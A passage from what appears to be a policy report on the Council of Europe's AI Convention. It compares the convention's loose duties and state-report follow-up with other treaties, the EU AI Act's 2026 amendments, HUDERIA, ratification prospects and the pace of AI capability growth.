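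This is the most encouraging result for a treaty without sanctions, and it comes from the same field as the two framework conventions. Under the torture convention, a committee of independent experts reads governments' reports, questions officials in public and publishes its conclusions. The Minorities Convention works in much the same way, with country visits as well. But under the AI Convention as it stands, a government would report to other governments, and nobody would have the task of challenging its report.

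Reports that nobody checks are less reliable. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 commentary on global health law, notes that critics routinely question countries' assessments of their own readiness for epidemics because governments can manipulate them. The World Health Organization responded by introducing outside evaluations, but the commentary describes these as voluntary and still limited in use. It cites a review of practice that favours combining self-reporting with independent checks. Governments have even more room to overrate themselves when they report on whether their AI notices are "appropriate for the context", because that is harder to measure than, for example, the number of laboratories in a country.

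The broadest evidence on penalties comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022). Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The team then combined the results of 82 higher-quality studies and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects.

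The team also found that, of the treaty features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties on human rights, the environment and other subjects more effective. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, say that such mechanisms "could lead to" better treaties. That caution is appropriate because the selection problem also affects treaty design. Governments may add penalties mainly where they already want a treaty to work, in which case part of the apparent benefit comes from their determination.

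How these findings apply also depends on what counts as enforcement. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a published plan for a similar review, lists "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. If Hoffman's team used an equally broad definition, the Advisory Committee's public criticism might count as a weak form of enforcement. In light of their findings, the Minorities Convention would then look better than a treaty with no public criticism. The AI Convention would have this form of enforcement only if its Conference of the Parties decided to allow criticism of governments by name.

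The review also found that successful treaties seemed to work more through social pressure and shared expectations than through slow legal change. This fits what Creamer and Simmons saw in the reporting process. The finding suggests that a treaty without a court can still have some effect if people notice when a government falls short.

### Do deeper treaties lose members?

Loose duties that do little for each party could still be worthwhile if they attract many more countries, a possibility Downs and colleagues raised in 1996. They observed that many deeply cooperative treaties have few members and suggested that this might be deliberate, because a small group of willing states can set and enforce higher standards. They left open whether governments have to choose between deep cooperation and wide membership.

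In the chatbot example, the loose treaty added 54 notices with all ten states as members. The firm treaty could add 70 with only two members, if one went from 40 notices to 90 and the other from 40 to 60. But selection could reverse this result. If the only two states willing to join already had notices on 85 chatbots each, reaching 90 would add just ten notices in total, and the loose treaty would do more good.

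Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, tested this on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They split depth into separate features and compared how many countries joined:

- Treaties with more specific duties attracted fewer members.
- Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not noticeably put countries off.
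- Financial or technical help attracted more members, and so did procedures for settling disputes.

The first result supports the idea that vague duties bring in more countries. Onderco and Vignoli found that states joined precise disarmament treaties faster, but what a government mostly learns from a precise pollution limit is how much it will have to spend. Minority-language teaching is closer to pollution control in this respect, since the government that provides it bears the main cost.

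Bernauer and colleagues' second result matters more for the AI Convention, because if monitoring does not drive countries away, the negotiators may have gained few members by leaving out an expert committee. Hathaway found that governments with poor torture records avoided the optional complaints procedure, which is a reason for caution. However, a committee that publishes advice is less threatening than a formal complaint, and 39 states had ratified the Minorities Convention by 2022 even though it had such a committee.

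### What to expect from loose duties, state reports and no sanctions

The studies differ in what they measured and in how closely their treaties resemble the two framework conventions.

| Study | What it measured | Resemblance to the two conventions |
|---|---|---|
| von Stein; Simmons and Hopkins | The effect of accepting one duty | Low: a precise financial rule |
| Hathaway | The effect of joining, and who accepts complaints procedures | Moderate: human rights, but mostly firm duties |
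| Fariss | The effect of changing standards on human rights scores | Moderate: mainly useful as a check on other studies |
| Simmons (2009) | The effect of joining in different political systems | Moderate: human rights, but mostly firm duties |
| Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui | The effect of joining on repressive states over time | Low: most Council of Europe members are democracies |
| Creamer and Simmons | Monitoring through state reports | High for the Minorities Convention, lower for the AI Convention |
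| Hoffman and colleagues | Enforcement and other design features | Mixed: many subjects, including human rights |
| Bernauer and colleagues | Specific duties, monitoring and enforcement, but only their effect on membership | Low: environmental treaties |

No study in the table estimates how vague wording affects compliance after a country has joined. The second step in the argument against framework conventions, that vague duties lead to weak compliance, therefore has little direct statistical support, but no good test has refuted it either. To test it well, a researcher would need to score how loosely each duty is worded, then track what governments did under loose and firm duties on similar subjects.

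The research suggests that a treaty with loose duties, state reports and no sanctions has a small average effect, which varies a great deal between countries. Such a treaty would probably help most where people can use it to put pressure on their own government, and least where the government rejects its aims. Its compliance rate would look good in either case because the duties are easy to meet.

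The Minorities Convention has a better chance than this description implies, since its experts visit countries and publish what they find. The AI Convention matches the description more closely, unless its Conference opens the reports to outside scrutiny. Its national oversight bodies could make a larger difference if governments give them the power to impose penalties. These studies cannot show how well that would work, because they cover enforcement between states, not regulators within them.

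## Other treaties with similar designs

Large statistical studies rarely measure how treaties are worded, so it helps to compare a few Council of Europe treaties closely. The table sorts five of them by how precise their duties are and by who follows up on them. A treaty counts as precise if its main duties name the crimes, powers or services that a country must have, and as loose if they leave most of those choices to the government. Follow-up counts as expert if independent specialists assess each party, and as governmental if only state representatives do.

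| Treaty | Duties | Follow-up | Entry into force | Parties | A documented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minorities Convention (1995) | Loose | Experts: the Advisory Committee | February 1998 | 38 states | Cyprus extended the treaty to its Roma |
| Istanbul Convention on violence against women (2011) | Precise | Experts: a group called GREVIO | August 2014 | 38 states and the EU | Some parties redefined rape around lack of consent |
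| Budapest Convention on cybercrime (2001) | Precise | Governments: a committee of the parties | July 2004 | 82 states | At least 30 countries are changing their laws to fit its second protocol |
| Oviedo Convention on biomedicine (1997) | Mixed | Governments: a bioethics committee | December 1999 | 31 states | The European Court of Human Rights cites its rule on consent |
| AI Convention (2024) | Loose | Governments: the Conference of the Parties | Not yet | None, but two ratifications | None yet |

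The Minorities and Istanbul Conventions are both in force in 38 of the 46 member states. If looser duties attracted many more members, the Minorities Convention should have many more than the Istanbul Convention, especially as it opened for signature 16 years earlier. But more governments may be willing to act against domestic violence than to grant minority rights.

### Precise duties with experts: the Istanbul Convention

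Parties to the Istanbul Convention must make stalking and forced marriage crimes and give the authorities power to order a violent partner out of a shared home. The experts who monitor compliance can check whether a country has such a power, so they have less need to argue about how much effort is enough.

Gurmai (2026), in *Promoting the Istanbul Convention and improving its implementation*, counts 52 country reports by GREVIO, the convention's expert group, and lists changes the group found in national law. Some countries now define rape by the lack of consent, which lets prosecutors pursue cases without evidence of force or threats. Others have introduced barring orders or new criminal offences. The European Court of Human Rights also draws on GREVIO's findings, so the group can influence the law even in countries that have not joined the convention.

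Gurmai wrote her report for the Parliamentary Assembly, which promotes the treaty, and she does not separate the treaty's effect from the effects of public campaigns or EU law. But the changes she reports are specific enough for a researcher to trace.

Services have improved less reliably than laws. GREVIO still finds that shelters are underfunded and, outside some areas, too few. Campaign groups told the Assembly in 2025 that only one in 200 rapes in the EU leads to a conviction. Shelters, much like minority-language schools, need staff and a budget every year, whereas a parliament only has to pass a new definition of rape once.

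Precise duties and active experts have not made membership of the Istanbul Convention secure either. Türkiye was the first country to ratify it, in 2012, and left by presidential decree in 2021. Latvia's parliament voted to leave in autumn 2025. The president sent the law back to parliament, and more than 10,000 people protested in Riga, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026). The decision now falls to the next parliament, which may leave it off the agenda. Much of the opposition concerns the treaty's ideas about gender, so the precision of its duties is not the obvious cause.

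### Precise duties with governments only: the Budapest Convention

Parties to the Budapest Convention must make hacking a crime and let the police order companies to preserve data. The Cybercrime Convention Committee, which represents the parties, follows up on the treaty, and no independent experts check whether parties comply. According to the Council of Europe, the committee's consultations aim at "facilitating" the treaty's use and implementation, exchanging information and considering amendments. Article 23 of the AI Convention gives the Conference of the Parties a similar role in equally mild terms.

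The committee first met in March 2006, according to the Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX and T-CY* (2026), more than 20 months after the treaty entered into force. It has since published guidance on what the treaty's terms cover and assessed how parties carry out particular articles, including those on preserving data. A committee of governments can therefore do more than its mandate suggests if its members want it to.

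The Convention on Cybercrime is still attracting new members. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties in June 2026 and 13 open invitations to join. Evidence on national law is encouraging but less clear. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that 54% of states had specific powers to investigate cybercrime largely in place by the end of 2025. That figure appears to cover countries worldwide, not only parties, so it does not measure compliance with the treaty.

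Governments have a practical reason to make the Budapest Convention work. If somebody defrauds a pensioner in Portugal and the evidence is on a server in Japan, the Portuguese police need Japanese law to let someone preserve it. The Japanese police may later need the same help from Portugal. Governments don't need this kind of help from each other to provide minority-language schools or require notices on chatbots. The Budapest Convention's success without experts is therefore weak evidence that the AI Convention can succeed without them.

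### Does the Oviedo Convention belong beside the AI Convention?

The Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe wrote in response to rapid advances in medicine and biology, is the treaty most similar in design to the AI Convention. In 1991 the Committee of Ministers asked for a framework convention open to non-member states, with protocols on organ transplants and medical research. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), the treaty contains only the most important principles and leaves more detailed questions to protocols.

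The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) contains some duties as loose as any in the Minorities Convention. Article 3 requires governments to make their best efforts, as far as resources permit, to provide fair access to health care, and the drafters did not want patients to be able to sue over it. But Article 5 allows doctors to treat a patient only after she has given free and informed consent, and Article 11 bans discrimination based on a person's genetic heritage. The drafters expected that courts in many countries could apply the provisions on individual rights directly, whereas the Minorities Convention's drafters intended that courts would not apply its provisions directly.

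The reservations also show how exact some of the duties are. Article 20 lets doctors take bone marrow from a child only in exceptional cases, and only for a brother or sister. Overheid.nl's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* lists seven states with reservations affecting this article. Denmark wanted to let a child donate to a parent, because the child might otherwise lose its mother or father. Türkiye had the opposite objection, because its law did not allow such donations at all. Governments would probably not have made reservations about such details if the treaty had required only an effort.

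The Oviedo Convention's follow-up is a better match for the AI Convention's. A party has to explain how its law implements the Oviedo Convention only if the Council of Europe's Secretary General asks, and no independent experts assess the answer. The AI Convention goes further by making reports compulsory.

The Oviedo Convention has the same type of follow-up as the AI Convention but firmer duties. Any success it has had may be partly due to those duties, and would be hard for the AI Convention to repeat. The Oviedo Convention's failures are more worrying, because the AI Convention, with its looser duties, could easily share them.

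### Who ratified the Oviedo Convention

Twenty-one states signed the Oviedo Convention when it opened on 4 April 1997, the same number that signed the Minorities Convention on its first day. It needed five ratifications, including four from member states. Denmark provided the fifth in August 1999, and the treaty entered into force that December, almost 32 months after it opened. At 27 months, the AI Convention's present age, the Oviedo Convention had four ratifications, compared with two for the AI Convention and nine for the Minorities Convention.

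The treaty grew despite a slow start. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 parties, the latest being Armenia, which ratified in October 2025. Finland and France both signed on the first day, but Finland took more than twelve years to ratify and France more than fourteen.

Several large countries have still not ratified the treaty. Germany and the United Kingdom have never signed it, while Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden have signed without ratifying. The treaty was probably too permissive for Germany, where the dispute was fierce. According to *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, a page by the German bioethics centre DRZE, critics objected that the treaty allows research on people who cannot consent, although only under strict conditions. It was probably too strict for the United Kingdom, where the law lets scientists create embryos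 for research, which Article 18 forbids.

Germany, Belgium and Poland abstained when the Committee of Ministers voted to adopt the biomedicine convention, according to a note in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine and Explanatory Report*. None of the three has ratified it, which suggests that early opposition can last for decades.

No country outside the Council of Europe has signed the treaty either, although it was open to those that helped write it. The AI Convention already has five signatories from outside the organisation.

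### What the courts did with it

The European Court of Human Rights refers to the Oviedo Convention when it applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In V.C. v. Slovakia (2011), doctors had obtained a Roma woman's signature while she was in labour and sterilised her during a Caesarean delivery. The Court cited the Oviedo Convention among other standards on consent, and found that Slovakia had violated the European Convention. In Glass v. United Kingdom (2004), the Court compared British rules on consent with the Oviedo Convention even though Britain had not signed it.

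The Court was much less willing to explain what the Oviedo Convention itself means. Article 29 lets a party or the bioethics committee ask the Court for an advisory opinion. The committee eventually asked what "protective conditions" national law must include under Article 7, which allows treatment of a serious mental disorder without consent subject to those conditions.

Suppose a hospital treats a man against his will, and national law gives him an appeal that takes six weeks. An answer from the Court might have helped governments and patients judge whether such an appeal was good enough.

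*The ECtHR’s Decision to Dismiss the First Request Submitted Under Article 29* (Asta, 2022) describes why the Court declined the request in September 2021. The Court called the Oviedo Convention a framework treaty whose principles later protocols were meant to develop. It also held that Article 7 deliberately leaves states some latitude, which an abstract interpretation should not take away. The Court thought that a protocol on the subject, which was under way, fitted the treaty's approach better than such an interpretation.

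Four judges disagreed, arguing that a court can interpret the words already in a treaty even if a protocol might follow. Asta also finds the majority's reasoning unconvincing and thinks the procedure may never be used again. The dissenters have the better argument, because governments may never agree on the protocol and patients need to know their rights now.

The decision matters for the AI Convention even though that treaty gives the Court no advisory role. The AI Convention also leaves states latitude on purpose, with phrases such as "as appropriate for the context". A court that takes this view of framework treaties would probably let governments interpret those phrases too. The Court could still use the AI Convention to support a ruling based on the European Convention on Human Rights, as it did with the Oviedo Convention in the Slovak case.

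### Protocols that lose members along the way

Four protocols have added more detailed rules to the Oviedo Convention's framework. Each needed five ratifications to enter into force, as the convention did.

| Protocol | Opened for signature | Entry into force | Ratifications by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on human cloning | January 1998 | March 2001 | 24 |
| Organ and tissue transplants | January 2002 | May 2006 | 15 |
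| Biomedical research | January 2005 | September 2007 | 13 |
| Genetic testing for health purposes | November 2008 | July 2018 | 6 |

Only Moldova, Montenegro, Portugal and Slovenia have ratified all four protocols, and seven parties to the main treaty have ratified none. A patient's protection therefore depends on which protocols her country has joined. The protocol banning cloning was the simplest and the most popular, perhaps because few governments wanted to allow cloning.

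The fifth protocol, the one the Court was waiting for, may not be adopted. It would regulate when hospitals may detain or treat people with mental disorders against their will. Drafting began in 2012 and finished in 2020, but the Parliamentary Assembly did not receive the text for its opinion until February 2025. The Assembly's *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2026) rejects the text as it stands. The Assembly cites objections that the protocol conflicts with the UN disability rights convention, which every Council of Europe member has ratified, and suggests a more flexible instrument, such as a recommendation.

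The unanimous rejection did not end the dispute. Heuwing (2026), in *A Vote Against Making Things Worse*, points out that the UN committee on disability rights wants to abolish involuntary treatment, while the European human rights system seeks to regulate it. A protocol that adds safeguards therefore looks like progress under the European approach but like official approval of coercion under the committee's. In July 2026, 13 organisations were still asking the Council of Europe to withdraw the draft, according to Mental Health Europe's *Joint Statement* (2026). By then the Council had adopted a non-binding recommendation on patients' autonomy.

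In this case, the effort to write firmer rules has so far produced a softer instrument, 14 years after the work began. Many disability groups would prefer no protocol to this one, so the people affected do not always want more detailed rules.

The Budapest Convention's protocols also have fewer parties than the convention itself. Of its 82 parties, 38 have joined the first protocol, on racist and xenophobic material. The second, on electronic evidence, opened for signature in May 2022. By June 2026 it had four parties, one short of the five it needs to enter into force, and another 48 states had signed but not ratified it.

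### When framework treaties harden quickly

The best-known example of a loose treaty soon followed by strict rules is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985. It required them to take "appropriate measures" according to their means and capabilities, but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting gases, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs altogether.

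Unusually, the protocol came two and a half years after the convention and a year before the convention entered into force. The next table compares four framework treaties with their protocols. The times run from adoption for the three UN treaties and from opening for signature for the Oviedo Convention. The figures for the climate and tobacco conventions come from a list by KEI, a group that campaigns on access to knowledge.

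| Subject of the framework treaty | Years to entry into force | Later protocols | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1985) | 3.5 | Limits on CFCs (1987) | 1.3 |
| Climate (1992) | 1.9 | Emission targets (1997) | 7.2 |
| Biomedicine (1997) | 2.7 | Four protocols (1998–2008) | 2.6 to 9.6 |
| Tobacco (2003) | 1.8 | Illicit trade (2012) | 5.9 |

Outside the ozone case, most of the protocols took longer to enter into force than the general treaty. This comparison has the advantage of covering treaties on the same subject, and it gives some support to the idea that governments ratify general duties faster. But protocols often start with a smaller pool of possible members, and officials may treat them as less urgent. The thresholds for entry into force also differ in the ozone and climate cases. The UN convention on children's rights, which is on KEI's list, is a clear counterexample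 to any simple rule, because it is not a framework treaty but entered into force in less than ten months.

Several things helped governments act quickly on ozone. When they adopted the Vienna Convention, they also asked for negotiations on a CFC protocol, with a conference in 1987 if possible. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Limits were easy to express as numbers, because governments could count the tonnes of CFCs produced and imported. A fairly small group of companies made the gases, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986.

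A country that cut its own CFCs would still suffer if others kept producing them, so each government also had a reason to want a strict treaty. The Montreal Protocol added pressure by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

The Minorities Convention had almost none of these advantages. Its drafters could not agree on whom it should protect, companies had no reason to ask for common rules, and most other states lost little when a government neglected its minorities.

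After work on the protocol on cultural rights stopped, other attempts to strengthen the treaty also failed. According to Asta, an Italian proposal in 2000 would have let the European Court of Human Rights give advisory opinions on the treaty, as it can for the Oviedo Convention. Member governments adopted neither this proposal nor a similar one the Parliamentary Assembly made in 2001.

AI has some of the features that helped the ozone treaties. A few large companies build the most capable systems, and governments have some interest in common rules for them. But governments have much less interest in how another country's benefits offices, police and courts use AI. Fairness in a benefits system also has no obvious unit of measurement, as CFCs do in tonnes. A narrow protocol, such as one on telling people when they are dealing with a machine, would be easier to write than a general one. The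 Oviedo record suggests that even a narrow protocol might attract only some of the parties.

### How far five treaties can take the comparison

Each group has only one or two treaties, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a treaty's design from the effect of its subject. The Budapest Convention has precise duties and no independent expert committee, but it also deals with crimes that police forces want to solve. A treaty on minority languages with the same design might well have had few members and little influence.

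The selection problem from the statistical studies applies here too. Governments largely agreed about hacking before they accepted precise duties on it, so the Budapest Convention might have done well even with looser duties. A comparison of five treaties cannot correct for this.

The results in the first table are also different kinds of change (a new definition of rape, a citation in a judgment and the inclusion of the Cyprus Roma), and each is a favourable example. The amount of evidence varies widely between treaties. GREVIO and the Advisory Committee publish regular findings on each country, so the treaties they monitor have long lists of known failures. Nobody produces comparable reports on the Oviedo Convention, so it is hard to tell whether its parties comply well or whether nobody has looked.

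The choice of treaties also affects the comparison. The Council of Europe's 1981 convention on data protection also applies general principles to a new technology and has a committee of government representatives. More than fifty countries have joined it, including several outside Europe. If it replaced the Oviedo Convention in the table, the outlook for the AI Convention's membership would seem considerably better.

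## The AI Convention in practice so far

Governments have taken only a few steps under the AI Convention since it opened for signature in September 2024, but those steps are more direct evidence of how it will work than the history of any older treaty. They also show that the convention depends heavily on other law, above all the EU's AI Act.

### What the EU and Ukraine promised about private companies

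Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI Convention, each party either applies the treaty's main duties to private companies or takes "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's list for the convention has recorded one declaration of each kind since March 2025.

When the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It will do this by implementing the AI Act, and other EU laws may also contribute, according to the declaration. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration names no law, measure or date, and it excludes the territory that Russia occupies until Ukraine regains control there.

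Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Uruguay signed in the same period without a declaration. The treaty allows a government to wait until it ratifies to make one, so Bosnia and Herzegovina had to make its choice by October 2026, when it ratified.

Suppose an employer uses AI to reject job applicants. An applicant in Vienna can cite the convention's duty on risk management, the EU's promise to apply that duty to companies, and the law meant to fulfill that promise, and she can identify anything the law leaves out. Once Ukraine ratifies, an applicant in Kyiv can ask what the "other appropriate measures" are and whether they fit the convention's purpose. But if the government points to a voluntary code for employers, she will find it hard to show that the convention required more.

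The EU's declaration has limits too. It covers only AI systems in the EU, not those that European companies sell for use elsewhere. The EU could also argue that whatever the AI Act requires is enough. The wording favours a stricter reading, because the EU promised to apply the convention's "principles and obligations" and named the Act as the means. The two readings would lead to different results if the EU weakened the Act.

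### The AI Act as a means of enforcement

The AI Act gives the EU the regulators and fines that the convention lacks. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office supervise companies, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority. A large company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

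Some of the Act's duties are also firmer than the convention's. The convention requires states only to "seek to ensure" that users are told they are dealing with AI, whereas Article 50 of the Act requires companies to design chatbots so that users are told, unless it is obvious, with an exception for some police work. The convention's explanatory report has much the same exceptions, so they are clearly compatible with a firm duty.

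But the EU can change the Act without asking the other parties to the convention, and it did so less than eight weeks after ratifying. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which are the Act's most demanding rules for most companies. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those duties were due to start. The table combines the new dates from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, with the dates that the law firm Steptoe lists as unchanged in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

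| Date | What applies from then | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2026 | The original bans, and duties on general-purpose AI models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, including notice of chatbots | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 |
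| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems in products with their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 |

The EU said it postponed the start date because the technical standards that companies need were late, as were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had wanted the new date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member governments insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates at least let job applicants know when employers' duties begin.

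The delay could leave the EU bound by the convention before the EU's main means of implementing it applies. If the convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the earliest date still realistic, its duty to manage risks would bind the EU eight months before the Act's rules on hiring systems applied. EU data protection and equality law would cover part of the gap. The postponement did not contradict the EU's declaration, which gives no dates for the Act's duties.

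The other amendments weakened the Act in some ways and strengthened it in others. The Act used to require companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures that "support the development" of that understanding. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which will take some systems out of the high-risk category. But it added two bans and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, as the law firm Orrick notes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

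Once the convention is in force, it will limit how far the EU can weaken the Act, because agreements that the EU concludes bind its own institutions. But the convention sets a low minimum, and the EU would probably still meet it after replacing the firm duty on chatbot notices with a duty to make a reasonable effort.

### Where the Act does not cover the convention

European Interest describes the AI Act and related EU laws as more protective than the convention. That is true of many duties on companies, but the Act and the convention differ in scope.

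The convention applies to everything public authorities do with AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU's AI Act also covers public authorities, but its most demanding duties apply only to listed uses. Suppose a city uses AI to decide which council flats to repair first, and the system repeatedly ranks one district last. If that use is not on the Act's list, the city has few duties under the Act. The convention would still require measures to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination, so the EU cannot rely on the Act alone to comply with it.

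National security is a second gap. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law. The EU can do little about this, because its treaties leave national security to the member states, and none of the 27 has signed the convention. Neither text therefore covers an intelligence agency in an EU country, though the European Convention on Human Rights still binds its government.

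### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's risk assessment method

The Council of Europe has put most of its practical work into HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Committee of Ministers approved the method in February 2025 and a more detailed set of checklists in February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both.

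A benefits office that wanted AI to flag suspicious claims could use the method like this:

1. It describes the system, the people it affects and the ways it could go wrong. It might find, for example, that past investigations concentrated on immigrants, so that the training data would teach the system to do the same. It then judges how serious and how likely each harm is, which determines how much further work the system needs.
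2. It consults claimants and others who might be affected.
3. It assesses the harms in detail: how grave they are, how many people they would reach, whether anyone could reverse them, and how probable they are.
4. It plans remedies, such as having an official check every flagged claim and giving claimants a way to object. It repeats the assessment as the system or its use changes.

An office using the method also considers at the start whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. If it took this question seriously, it might decide not to buy the system.

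HUDERIA has no legal effect. Parties may use all, some or none of it, and by its own terms it is not "an interpretative aid" for the AI Convention. The Advisory Committee's commentaries on the Minorities Convention are not binding either, but they do interpret that treaty. HUDERIA cannot officially do the same for the AI Convention's duty on risk management. A claimants' group can still ask a government that ignored HUDERIA what it used instead, because parties must meet that duty in some way.

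There are early signs of use. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) records that about 90 people, including staff of justice ministries, data protection authorities and security services, attended a training course in Strasbourg in June 2025. Ukraine has tried the method in a programme where AI start-ups work with ministry experts. The programme is a concrete example of the "other appropriate measures" Ukraine promised, but it is voluntary, so it will not reach a company that wants to avoid scrutiny. The report does not record whether any company changed its product as a result.

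### Who is preparing the follow-up

The committee that negotiated the convention ended its work in 2025. A new one, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), is the convention's "custodian" until the Conference of the Parties exists. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) instruct it to promote signatures and ratifications, and list eleven products it must deliver by the end of 2027. Seven of these concern HUDERIA. None of the eleven is a draft of the Conference's rules of procedure or a format for state reports.

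This is a missed opportunity, because the Conference will have only twelve months to adopt its rules. The group that prepared the Minorities Convention's monitoring first met 19 months before that treaty entered into force. A group for the AI Convention would have had to start in September 2025 to have as much time before an entry into force in April 2027. CDNET meets in full only twice a year, for three days each time, and its next meeting is on 6–8 April 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET*. The Committee of Ministers could still give CDNET the task, or officials could prepare a draft for the first parties.

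CDNET is also a poor guide to how the Conference will act, because all 46 member governments can vote in it, including those that have not signed the convention. The EU, which was the first to ratify, may attend but not vote. In April 2026 the committee elected a nine-member bureau to steer its work, and only two members, from Switzerland and the United Kingdom, come from countries that have signed in their own right. The EU is less of an outsider than its lack of a vote suggests, since its 27 member states hold most of the votes. Even so, the governments now planning the follow-up may not be the ones subject to it.

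Outside groups have better access than they had during the negotiations, when governments kept them out of the drafting group. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) lists 34 organisations that CDNET admitted as observers in April, including campaign groups, a trade union confederation, and networks of national human rights institutions and equality bodies. Türkiye objected to another applicant, a network that campaigns against online hate, and the committee postponed its decision. If the Conference also admitted these observers and published state reports, they could do some of the checking that the treaty assigns to no one else.

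On 4 September 2026, without waiting for ratifications, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on teaching people of all ages about AI. Eunews describes it as implementing Article 20 of the convention. The recommendation addresses all 46 member governments, far more than have ratified the convention, but is not binding. Before governments adopted the convention, a PACE committee expected reporting, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" by the Conference to strengthen it over time. There is no Conference yet, so the Council has been able to offer only advice and training.

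### Which governments plan to ratify

Switzerland has the most detailed public plan. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and is drafting a law to carry it out, with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* gave the end of 2026 as the target for opening public consultation on the draft. By October 2026 the target had moved to spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. Parliament must then consider the law, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify before 2028.

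The Swiss case is the best evidence so far that the convention can change national law. Switzerland has no general law on AI and does not have to adopt the EU's. It might have legislated on AI anyway, but the government presents its draft law as a way to bring the convention into Swiss law. The case also suggests that a government may ratify slowly because it takes the treaty seriously.

Switzerland has not yet settled how strict its rules for companies will be. The government wants general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, and sector-specific rules elsewhere. It also plans to rely partly on industry standards and voluntary commitments, and has published model text that companies can copy into their own codes of conduct. Switzerland could end up with binding duties for some private uses of AI and voluntary commitments for others.

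The British government has said that ratification will "enhance" existing laws and measures. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, asked in February 2026 when Britain would ratify the convention, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026). He asked again in June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

At CDNET's meeting in April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel reported efforts to speed up ratification. Only Moldova's ratification would count toward the two still needed from member states. Norway and Japan reported no such efforts, though they could be preparing without announcing it. Norway may find ratification easier than most countries because the EU has marked the AI Act as relevant to the European Economic Area, the single market that Norway shares with the EU. If the two sides add the Act to their agreement, Norway will need much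 of the supervision that the convention requires anyway. Ukraine has signed, made its choice about companies and tested HUDERIA, but its war may delay ratification.

The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. It remains a non-voting observer in CDNET, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)*. Even if it ratified, Article 3 would let it choose voluntary measures for its AI companies, which are among the most important in the world.

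### Reports every few years and AI that changes every few months

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and most of its tasks involve software. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours in about half of attempts.

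The table shows what would happen during several official waiting periods if that rate continued.

| Period | Length | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the Conference has to adopt its rules | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| The EU's delay for high-risk systems in listed fields | 16 months | 4.4 | 22 times |
| Median wait for an expert opinion under the Minorities Convention | 23 months | 6.4 | 84 times |
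| Time before a party's first report under the AI Convention | 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |
| Reporting interval under the Minorities Convention | 60 months | 16.7 | 100,000 times |

By the time a new party to the AI Convention has to report, models could be handling tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The five-year figure is only an extrapolation, since nobody can expect a trend to hold for that long. But even at half this rate of progress, task length would grow tenfold before the first report.

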